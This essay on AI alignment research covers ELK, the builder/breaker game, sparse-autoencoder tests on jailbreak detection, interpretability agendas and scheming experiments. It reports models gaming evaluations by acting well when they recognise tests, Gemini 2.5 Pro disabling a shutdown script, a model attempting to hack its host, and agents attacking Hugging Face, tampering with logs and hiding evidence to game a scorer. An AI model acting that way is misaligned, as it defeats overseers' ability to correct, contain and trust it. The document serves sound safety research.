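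One proposal is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool other people, then use the operator's own answers as training data. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer checks only for a few others and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer would now lose points in training. But the breaker can describe a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, one who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter matches the operator's answers and fails only when the AI exploits something that no human understands, such as an unknown fact about transistors, which no human operator could include in the training data.

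Another proposal is to penalize complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, whereas the direct translator only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor. Suppose the model of human thinking takes a million numbers to write down. If the translator takes ten thousand, the penalty selects the translator. But the size of the translator depends on the predictor. If the predictor describes the world in terms of atoms, a translator that can find "diamond" among its variables might take ten million numbers, and the penalty would then select the human simulator.

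A cleverer proposal uses the order of the predictor's computations. The predictor computes what happens in the vault first and the video last. The human simulator seems to need the video, so developers could penalize reporters that depend on results computed late. The breaker responds with a thief who hacks the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the hack has succeeded, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so can finish early, and it gives the wrong answer.

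Some counterexamples were less decisive. Penalizing slow reporters might work, because the direct translator can reuse calculations the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues could imagine training data on which the human simulator would still be faster, but they couldn't rule out data that would favour the translator, and they left the idea open.

### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to submit ELK proposals, offering $5,000 to $50,000 per prize. Under ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning proposal had to survive every counterexample published so far, so that a breaker would need a new assumption to defeat it. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first 30 proposals came from 25 people and earned $70,000. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals in total and awarded 32 prizes and 24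 honorable mentions, worth $274,000 altogether, though no proposal solved the problem.

One prizewinning idea involved a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a picture of the untouched room. On the first attempt this takes a second, on the next half a second, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video. Almost nothing in the vault differs between the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could penalize reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal values barely change. But a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes what is stored but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

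Many contestants suggested rewarding a reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task. A dishonest reporter could then pass hidden information to the second AI through its choice of words. ARC thought this was almost always possible, so proposals with this flaw earned only an honorable mention. Better versions restricted the wording and checked the answers for consistency. To defeat those, ARC had to assume that a reporter could efficiently hide information in made-up details that nobody could check, such as events on the far side of the Moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it paid full prizes for these versions.

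The contest produced some tricks and counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most submissions explored approaches ARC had already considered. ARC was surprised by how many submissions converged on the same approaches. This may mean there are few promising ones, but all the contestants had read the same report and were working from its examples, which could also explain the convergence.

### What became clearer

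Before the report, people could say that an AI should tell them what it knows, but they couldn't easily tell whether a given training method would achieve that. The report separated reporting what is happening from reporting what a person would believe is happening, both of which had counted as "giving correct answers". The underlying worry was older. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and relates it to earlier work on ontology identification, the problem of finding human concepts inside an unfamiliar model. ARC's contribution was to specify two rival reporters that behave identically in training, so that anyone proposing a method has to explain why it would produce one and not the other.

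Experimenters could also use the distinction. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, and found that simple probes of the models' internals could usually recover the right answer.

The report listed signs that together suggest a model knows an answer is wrong, without defining knowledge. The signs are that the question is about something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room, that the model understands how people use the words, and that some feature of its computation tracks the diamond and is the reason it predicts the video well. The researchers didn't claim that these conditions were necessary or sufficient. They saw no need for an exact definition yet, because every proposal so far had failed in a case where nobody doubted that the model knew the answer was wrong.

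The ELK researchers also declined to start by clarifying "agency" or "honesty". They argued that until a concrete situation requires a solution to such a problem, it is much harder to find one, or even to say what it should look like. This is the strongest practical case for application-led research in the literature on ELK, because the researchers could use the application to decide which confusions to leave unresolved.

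### From plans to concepts

Abram Demski, who had worked on embedded agency at MIRI, thought the same game could also show which confusions researchers need to resolve. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski (2022) suggests playing it with the whole alignment problem. The builder sketches a plan for avoiding catastrophe and states its assumptions. The breaker looks for assumptions that might be false and for cases in which the assumptions hold but the outcome is still bad. After a few rounds, neither player can tell whether the plan works until they know what a word like "optimization" or "values" means in it. They then need to define that word, and trying to do so may reveal other unclear terms.

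Demski uses this to connect Christiano's approach with MIRI's. He says theorists study agents and optimization because those terms keep turning up when people try to write plans. He thinks a researcher who chooses topics by explicit reasoning should know what plan a concept would fit into, because a solution to an isolated problem may not fit with solutions to other problems. He doesn't tell anyone to give up a project that simply seems important.

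A proposal can also change what a definition needs to achieve. Wentworth wanted concepts that still work under heavy optimization. Demski finds this too restrictive and gives the example of a quantilizer, a system that chooses at random from the best-rated fraction of the options a safe process might have produced. In the earlier example, where one deceptive plan is rated above 1,000 ordinary ones, a quantilizer that picks from the top 100 chooses the deceptive plan only 1% of the time. The rating is still flawed and would fail under stronger optimization, but it becomes usable because the theory of quantilizers specifies how much optimization is too much.

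### When a counterexample refutes a plan

If any conceivable network counts as a counterexample, every training method will fail. Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he decides that a story is convincing enough to abandon a method. Christiano answered that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible". He rejects stories that contradict themselves or conflict with an assumption about the world that he is willing to state.

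The ELK report adds that, in a counterexample, the model must understand the question, give an unambiguously wrong answer, and know better. These conditions stop the breaker from winning on borderline cases, but they don't require the case to be likely. A method must work even when the predictor is a Bayes net, though the researchers expect real networks to be much messier. They argue that messiness is unlikely to make honesty easier, so a method that fails in the simple case probably won't work in the complicated one. That is plausible for most of their examples, but it is an expectation about trained networks that playing the game can't confirm.

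Whether a counterexample refutes a proposal depends on what the builder claimed. One coherent story of failure refutes the claim that a method produces an honest reporter whatever the predictor is like. If the builder claims only that the method will probably work on the systems companies build in the next few years, the same story is just a reason to estimate how likely the failure is. Demski allows claims that a plan will probably work. If a plan needs at least one of ten fair coins to land heads, the breaker can point out that all ten might land tails. The chance of that is about 1 in 1,000, which may be too high when the result would be a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the builder can ignore the chance that they all land tails.

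He adds that an improbable story may be one of many. If a plan can fail in 50 independent ways, each with a 2% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 64%. A breaker who finds one of them therefore has a stronger objection to the plan than the 2% suggests.

People also mistake these stories for predictions. Demski says readers of alignment research could easily conclude that systems trained by reward are sure to "wirehead", or seize control of their own reward signal. The breaker claims only that training by reward doesn't rule this out, since a system that wants high reward and one that wants what its trainers want may behave identically until the first has a chance to cheat.

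In the comments on Demski's post, TurnTrout complained that the game leads researchers to discard promising methods. By repeatedly assuming that some speculative danger is real, they end up in "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space", designing elaborate schemes against problems that may never arise. TurnTrout gave the example of an agent rewarded for approaching diamonds. The agent might come to value diamonds early in training, and would then behave in a way that gave it no reason to learn to value the reward process. Researchers could find out under what conditions the agent learns to care about diamonds, instead of concluding that simple reward training can't work.

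Demski replied that the game already permits this. The builder can answer a counterexample with an argument or an experiment, and return to an abandoned method if the alternatives turn out worse. TurnTrout accepted that the criticism was of the game as he remembered people playing it, not of the ideal version. But Demski admitted that he is biased against experiments, because he doubts that observations of today's systems will apply to much more capable ones.

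The reply is a better defense of Demski's version than of the one in the ELK report, which rejects a method as soon as it fails in any coherent case. Even so, ARC kept the rejected ideas in play. The report says that a best guess at a practical approach would use many of them, and Christiano wanted applied work to proceed in parallel, partly because he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming. The greater risk is that other people will assume the rejected proposals are useless.

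### Heuristic arguments

ARC's later work on the vault starts from the reason the camera normally shows a diamond, which is that the diamond is on its pedestal and light from it reaches the lens. If the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond on a new occasion, but that explanation doesn't apply, people should be suspicious, even if they can't say what has gone wrong. To automate this check, ARC needs a formal account of what it means to explain a network's behaviour. A proof would be one kind of explanation, but proofs about complicated systems are usually too hard to find.

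Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for something weaker than a proof, which they call a heuristic argument. It gives a best guess that people revise when they notice something new. Its main ingredient is the presumption of independence, which says that if nobody knows how two events are related, the estimate should be

$$P(A\text{ and }B)\approx P(A)\times P(B)$$

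The example concerns twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in that range has about a 7.85% chance of being prime. If x being prime were independent of x + 2 being prime, both would be prime about 0.62% of the time, which gives roughly 6,160 pairs.

But they aren't independent. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. Both numbers avoid being multiples of 3 only one time in three, whereas independence would give four times in nine, so the estimate has to be multiplied by 3/4. Continuing through the primes gives

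$$2\times\frac34\times\frac{15}{16}\times\frac{35}{36}\times\cdots\approx1.32$$

The revised estimate is about 8,140 pairs, and the true number is 8,169. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but this argument gives a good reason to expect it.

The same presumption can also give a badly wrong estimate. For pairs of primes of the form x and x + 1, it again gives an estimate of about 6,160 pairs below a million. There is only one, 2 and 3, because one number in each pair is even and 2 is the only even prime. A heuristic argument can't rule out a relationship that nobody has noticed, so people need a way to combine such an argument with later ones.

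Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted a program, a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They listed six requirements:

1. The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
2. Estimates add up correctly.
3. A proof can force the estimate to respect what it proves.
4. Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
5. Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
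6. The estimator presumes independence when no argument says otherwise.

Simple candidates fail quickly. Suppose an estimator takes the midpoint between a quantity's proven lower and upper bounds. If A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything about them, the estimator gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of 1/2. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must occur. The researchers knew of no estimator that met all six requirements.

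This is the kind of problem theory-led research studies, but it came out of an application. It also resembles logical induction, since both involve estimating unproved mathematical facts. ARC has since put less effort into a formal language for all of mathematics and more into neural networks, including a small one that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC hopes to train an explanation alongside a network. People wouldn't be able to read the explanation, but a program could use it to detect when the network behaves as usual for an unusual reason.

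*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a 2025 series by a theorist who had worked at ARC for just over a year, explains why he became skeptical of the agenda. He worried mainly about brute facts, which have no explanation inside a network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people usually wrote it that way, and its weights contain no further reason. But if "the model behaves well when asked to" may also count as a brute fact, we can't use the explanation to tell whether the good behaviour is a pretence. Demanding too much explanation is also a problem. A model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon circles the Earth without encoding that gravity causes both, and a program searching for the best explanation could waste its compute rediscovering Newton's theory.

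ARC's usual answer was that an explanation needs to cover only as much as the model knows. The former researcher never understood how to make that precise. ARC now needed the definition of knowledge that the ELK report could do without, because a program that searches for explanations can't rely on people to recognize knowledge in clear cases. Another ARC researcher agreed that any realistic application would have to deal with brute facts learned from data. ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, which the former researcher thought was far too high.

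In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the plan had become bolder and easier to refute. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. For example, it wants to calculate how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, more accurately than it could by playing a batch of games. The only facts left unexplained would come from data from the outside world, and an explanation should include whichever of them are needed to predict the model's score in training. This is a proposed definition of what a model could have learned, and so the most it could know, from its training. ARC had not yet tested the definition because it first has to explain networks in settings that don't involve outside facts.

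## Testing concepts on trained models

Testing a concept on a trained model can expose failures that nobody had thought of, whereas in the game of builder and breaker people invent all the cases. In 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind tested one of their favourite tools on a task that they expected to suit it, and a much simpler method did better. The tool was supposed to find the "features" of a language model, so the result also cast doubt on what researchers had meant by a feature.

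### Features and sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents the text it is reading as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers first looked for numbers that each stood for one idea, such as one that was high whenever the text was about cats, but found that models don't work that way. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a guide for general readers, gives a toy example of what seems to happen instead. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread", so no neuron has a meaning of its own. With tens of thousands of neurons, such combinations could represent millions of ideas. Most researchers therefore came to define a feature as a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern across the whole list that stands for one idea.

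A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these patterns. It rewrites the activations x as a sum of directions:

$$x\ \approx\ b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here d is a direction, f is how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training penalizes both errors in the sum and the use of many directions at once, so the autoencoder has to describe each list of activations with a few directions from a very large set. Researchers then label a direction by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

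The method assumes that the most compact description of a model's activations uses the same ideas as the model does. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to test this, so researchers mostly judged autoencoders by whether they achieved a small error with few directions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* admits that the Google DeepMind team learned little this way in its first six months, because nobody knew what a lower but still nonzero error implied. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data, for which researchers do know the true features. It found that three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

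### A test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They chose detecting whether a user means harm, even when the request contains a jailbreak (wording designed to get a model to ignore its safety training). They expected a detector that relied on a few meaningful features to work well on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

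The comparison was with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in the field. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results, and a high total counts as a sign of harmful intent. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. Smith and colleagues trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training examples. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as those that quoted a dangerous request but asked the model merely to repeat it in capital letters.

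They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features fit them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed about half of the gap.

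To help locate the problem, the researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of on the activations themselves. The score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the information that a detector needs when the prompts change.

The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a feature that tracked question marks was among the best at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. The researchers removed this and similar flaws before running the comparison. That favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on question marks too.

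Other tests that year had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes under difficult conditions, such as scarce data or corrupted labels, and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders. They write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising early results repeatedly misled them, then disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests steering, which means altering a model's activations to bring a chosen concept into its answers. Simple methods again beat sparse autoencoders on this benchmark.

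The steering result has since become less clear. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that autoencoders come close to the benchmark's fine-tuning baseline when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. Some of the earlier failure may have come from choosing the wrong features or mislabeling the right ones. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that using very few features at once may not be crucial for steering, although autoencoders were designed around that property.

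### Whether the concept failed or only the tool

The word "feature" had combined several claims, and the tests affect them differently. A linear probe's weights are a direction in the activations, so its near-perfect score supports the claim that a direction can track an idea as complicated as harmful intent. The score doesn't show that the model uses that direction, or that the model's activations consist of a fixed stock of basic ideas. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model lacks a basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder may have worked properly, or has one that the autoencoder missed. They thought either answer counted against the autoencoder in practice.

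Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tested a general claim about classification, that detectors generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, rather than the idea of a complete decomposition. He expected that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into understandable ideas might not produce a better detector. One of the Google DeepMind researchers answered that the harmful-intent result was only part of the evidence, since other tasks had also gone badly and the few successes seemed contrived. The researcher argued that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, finding a use for them should have been easier.

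*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces the failure more specifically to training data that did not constrain the autoencoder enough to determine which features should carry over to new situations. The ad hoc definition has the same problem. Researchers can choose a set of features because it allows accurate reconstruction with few directions, but other sets do this about as well. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams who mapped the same model got different features.

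A feature's label can be correct and still mislead researchers about how the model will behave without that feature. Anthropic examined cases in which its model Claude Mythos Preview tried to hack the computer it was running on, and found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active. When researchers suppressed those features, the model became more aggressive. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model had been using them in thoughts such as "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it".

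The tests are therefore strong evidence against sparse autoencoders as a general-purpose tool, and weaker evidence against features. Their results also depended on the choice of task. Smith and colleagues had thousands of labelled examples, which a linear probe needs. Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable where nobody can collect such examples. One of his cases is in effect the guarded vault problem. A reader doubted that such cases would be common in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. The reader may be right about most tasks, but the vault problem was designed so that more effort wouldn't produce the labels.

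### Measurable tasks or full understanding

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would measure its progress on tasks related to safety. The paper's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the usual tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well because it recognized them. Researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They understood very little of what was happening inside the model, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better.

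Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied that month with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares the pragmatic approach to looking for a bug by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, and the programmer can draw the wrong conclusions from them. If she switches to a debugger, she may discover at once that several of her assumptions were false. Gao also argues that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working, which is a serious problem if future systems differ greatly from today's.

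Gao argues that the field has made progress by comparing circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which together had more than 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check such a circuit, they replace everything outside it with average values and test whether the model still produces the behaviour. But they find these circuits in new models that they train to be easy to read. Gao guesses that the methods will extend to existing models.

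A commenter pressed Gao on what full understanding would mean. The commenter argued that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in her head, and that she couldn't answer even one question about the model with certainty unless she had ruled out hidden structure elsewhere that would change the answer. The commenter saw no reason to call the aim ambitious if it is only to give more reliable answers than other methods do. Gao had already conceded that he had no watertight definition of full understanding, and said that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures anyone could devise. He wants the field to move gradually towards those measures. That is a reasonable way to proceed without a definition, since engineers have improved AI for years without agreeing on what general intelligence is.

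Both groups want measurements but disagree about what to measure. The Google DeepMind team wants even ambitious work to show results on tasks. Another commenter gave a good reason for not relying on tasks alone. If developers use a warning signal to shape a model, they encourage models that don't set off the signal, and some of those will have the same fault in a form the signal misses. Someone who understands the cause of the fault has a better chance of removing it.

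In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post from May 2026, the blogger yogesh predicts that task scores will crowd out understanding. The post argues that research that looks inside models is slow and has to compete with methods that don't, so the projects that survive will be those that did best on the task, whether or not anyone learned something about the model. Its example is a method from Anthropic that trains one network to describe another's activations in plain English. Anthropic warns that the description may include things that the activations don't contain.

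This is a fair warning to anyone who funds research by its scores, but the Google DeepMind team had already taken part of it into account. The team says a task can consist of testing a prediction about how a model works. In one experiment it recommends, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it, which they couldn't do well without learning something about the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a possible compromise in which developers build models to be interpretable from the start, but says it isn't clear whether this can ever give complete understanding.

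### A finding that began with a theory of the mind

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have told Newton or Darwin in advance how their theories would be useful, least of all within ten years. Bau made a similar point with a story about Galileo, who pointed his telescope at the sky when everyone else valued it for spotting ships. One of Bau's readers replied that this wasn't idle curiosity, because Galileo had long been thinking about the great scientific disputes of his time. Bau agreed and revised the post. Galileo's observations bore on the argument over whether the Earth moves, so they had something close to an application of the broader kind, though not a commercial one.

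A case from interpretability is more informative because its outcome is recent. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They started from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and that a thought becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that many other processes can read. They asked whether language models have anything that functions like this workspace, and took no position on whether models have experiences.

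They looked for activations that a model is ready to put into words. Suppose someone slightly changes the activations h at layer ℓ while the model reads a word at position t. The change affects the final layer at that word and at every later position t′. Averaging this effect over positions and over a thousand texts gives

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

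J is a table of numbers that converts a change in the middle of the network into its typical effect at the end. It is averaged over many texts to remove effects that depend on one particular text. W is the part of the network that turns final activations into a score for each word in its vocabulary. The result, called the Jacobian lens, is a ranked list of words that the model's present state inclines it to say, now or later.

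When the model is asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, "France" is active in this list, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. If researchers replace "France" with "China" inside the model, the answer changes to China's currency. The researchers had selected these representations only because the model could put them into words, and were surprised to find that it also reasons with them.

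A sparse autoencoder finds directions that describe the activations compactly, and people have to work out afterwards what they mean. The lens instead defines each direction by its effect on the model's output, so each comes with a word attached. The new definition has arbitrary parts too. The researchers describe the workspace as combinations of a small number of these directions, and admit that the number is somewhat arbitrary. The basic lens also misses ideas that take more than one of the model's word units to express, and gives mostly noise in about the first third of the network.

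The work has already had uses. During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggest that the model had recognized a test. Removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour not otherwise seen. The researchers also derived a training method from the theory. If a model reasons with things it might say, then changing what it would say should change how it reasons. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new representations.

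The project is good evidence that a basic question can lead to useful results quickly. It also resembles the exploratory work that the Google DeepMind team accepts. The team thinks some researchers should work purely out of curiosity, but expects too many to do so because they enjoy it.

### Scheming and the missing controls

Researchers have also tested trained models for "scheming", a concept that comes from arguments about future AI and, unlike features, has no formula. Critics say the concept is too loose for these experiments. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, and compare research on it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers read human traits into their animals, relied too much on anecdotes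 and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

A famous anecdote from that period shows the difficulty. The chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". She may have invented a name for swans, or just pointed out some water and then a bird. The anecdote alone isn't enough to tell which, but a researcher could have tested this by showing her a swan on dry land. An experiment that changes one thing in this way is called a control.

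The Google DeepMind team ran such a control on a model that seemed to resist shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems at a computer terminal when it learned that the machine would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that the conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute priority over the problems, it complied every time.

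The team concluded that the model had simply been confused. But its behaviour before the control fits Omohundro's argument fairly well, since his chess robot also resists shutdown only because shutdown would stop it from completing its task. In the control, a clear instruction was enough to end the resistance, so the model wasn't determined to keep running regardless of its instructions. Whether this makes the behaviour harmless depends on whether the worry is a secret wish to survive or a system that disables safeguards whenever its instructions are unclear.

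Controls sometimes make models look less safe. One control suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested, and revealed misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. The criticism that the field lacks a theory is only partly fair, because Carlsmith had already specified that a schemer must behave well in training as a means to power later. But an experiment in which a model lies once to finish a task doesn't test for that. If researchers call the result scheming anyway, readers will connect it with an argument that it doesn't support.

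### The agents in the Hugging Face incident

The incident of July 2026 gave researchers a large amount of behaviour to classify, although it was not an experiment on scheming. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer of their evaluation worked. Greenblatt writes in a summary that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, partly by trying to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents took part in discussions on an unapproved message board.

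Several existing concepts fit some of this.

| Concept | What it requires | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task | Well |
| Convergent subgoal | An intermediate aim that would help with many different goals | Well, for the agents' cooperation and concealment |
| Scheming, as Summerfield and colleagues describe it | Covert, strategic pursuit of a misaligned goal | Only if a good score obtained by cheating counts as a misaligned goal |
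| Scheming, as Carlsmith describes it | Good behaviour in training as a means to power later | Poorly, since the reported aim was the score |

Reward hacking is the best single description, although it doesn't explain the scale of the cooperation. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, suggested a simple explanation for the scale too. In the reader's explanation, the system tries very hard to complete its task, and talking to other agents, hiding information and influencing the evaluator all help it do so. This is Omohundro's argument applied to a system pursuing a score, and it doesn't require the agents to have any goal beyond the evaluation.

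The evidence for these motives comes from a short investigation of one incident, so it has the weakness that Summerfield and colleagues warn about. A control would help here too, such as giving similar agents a full description of the scorer and seeing whether they still tried to break out. If they did, an interest in the scorer couldn't be the whole explanation.

The right concept again depends on the decision. An engineer containing the agents needs to know that they cooperate and hide evidence of what they did, but doesn't need to know their ultimate aims. Those aims matter more to someone choosing a long-term remedy, because better scoring might remove the motive for reward hacking but would do nothing about a plan of the kind Carlsmith describes.

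### Whether anyone can judge success without a task

Carlsmith defines conceptual research as work that neither experiments nor formal methods can evaluate. AI models now do research, and developers can let a model try thousands of ideas if they can reliably recognize a good one. This is harder in conceptual research, so in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first. The automated researchers would spend much of their effort improving methods for evaluating both finished work and the process that produced it. People could then use these methods on research that is harder to check.

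Researchers have begun to automate the empirical part of alignment research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents to work on a single well-defined problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents did better than human researchers. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* to ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them and tried again.

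The agents made progress on all ten without reducing the models' general abilities. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception they closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, whereas human researchers closed 20%. For a model that started at 60%, that would be the difference between reaching 94% and 68%. The methods also worked on benchmarks the agents hadn't seen, on a tool that simulates long adversarial conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

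Those extra checks make it unlikely that the agents had only learned the quirks of one benchmark. But the checks all depend on an earlier decision about what counts as deception, which the agents had no reason to question. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and miss every lie that a model had planned more carefully. A researcher who finds that the benchmark defines lying too narrowly has done useful conceptual work, even though the finding doesn't improve any score on the benchmark.

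Suppose instead that an automated researcher proposes a new definition of deception. People can look for counterexamples and check whether the definition supports the arguments that rely on it, as they did with definitions of optimizers and causation. But specialists took years to find some of the faults in those definitions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to expect AI-written work to be harder to check. Training tends to remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The remaining mistakes may be unlike those that people make, and some arguments may be too difficult for people to assess. AI models that share data and training methods may also make the same errors, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people.

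Experiments can reduce this problem. A definition of scheming becomes partly testable once it implies that a certain change to a prompt will stop the behaviour, and the Google DeepMind team recommends looking for such predictions. But experiments can't show that the definition covers everything people should worry about. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests, an automated researcher told only to lower the score would have had nothing left to do. Anthropic's researchers went on to ask why the score had fallen, which required the idea that a model might behave well because it knows it is being tested.
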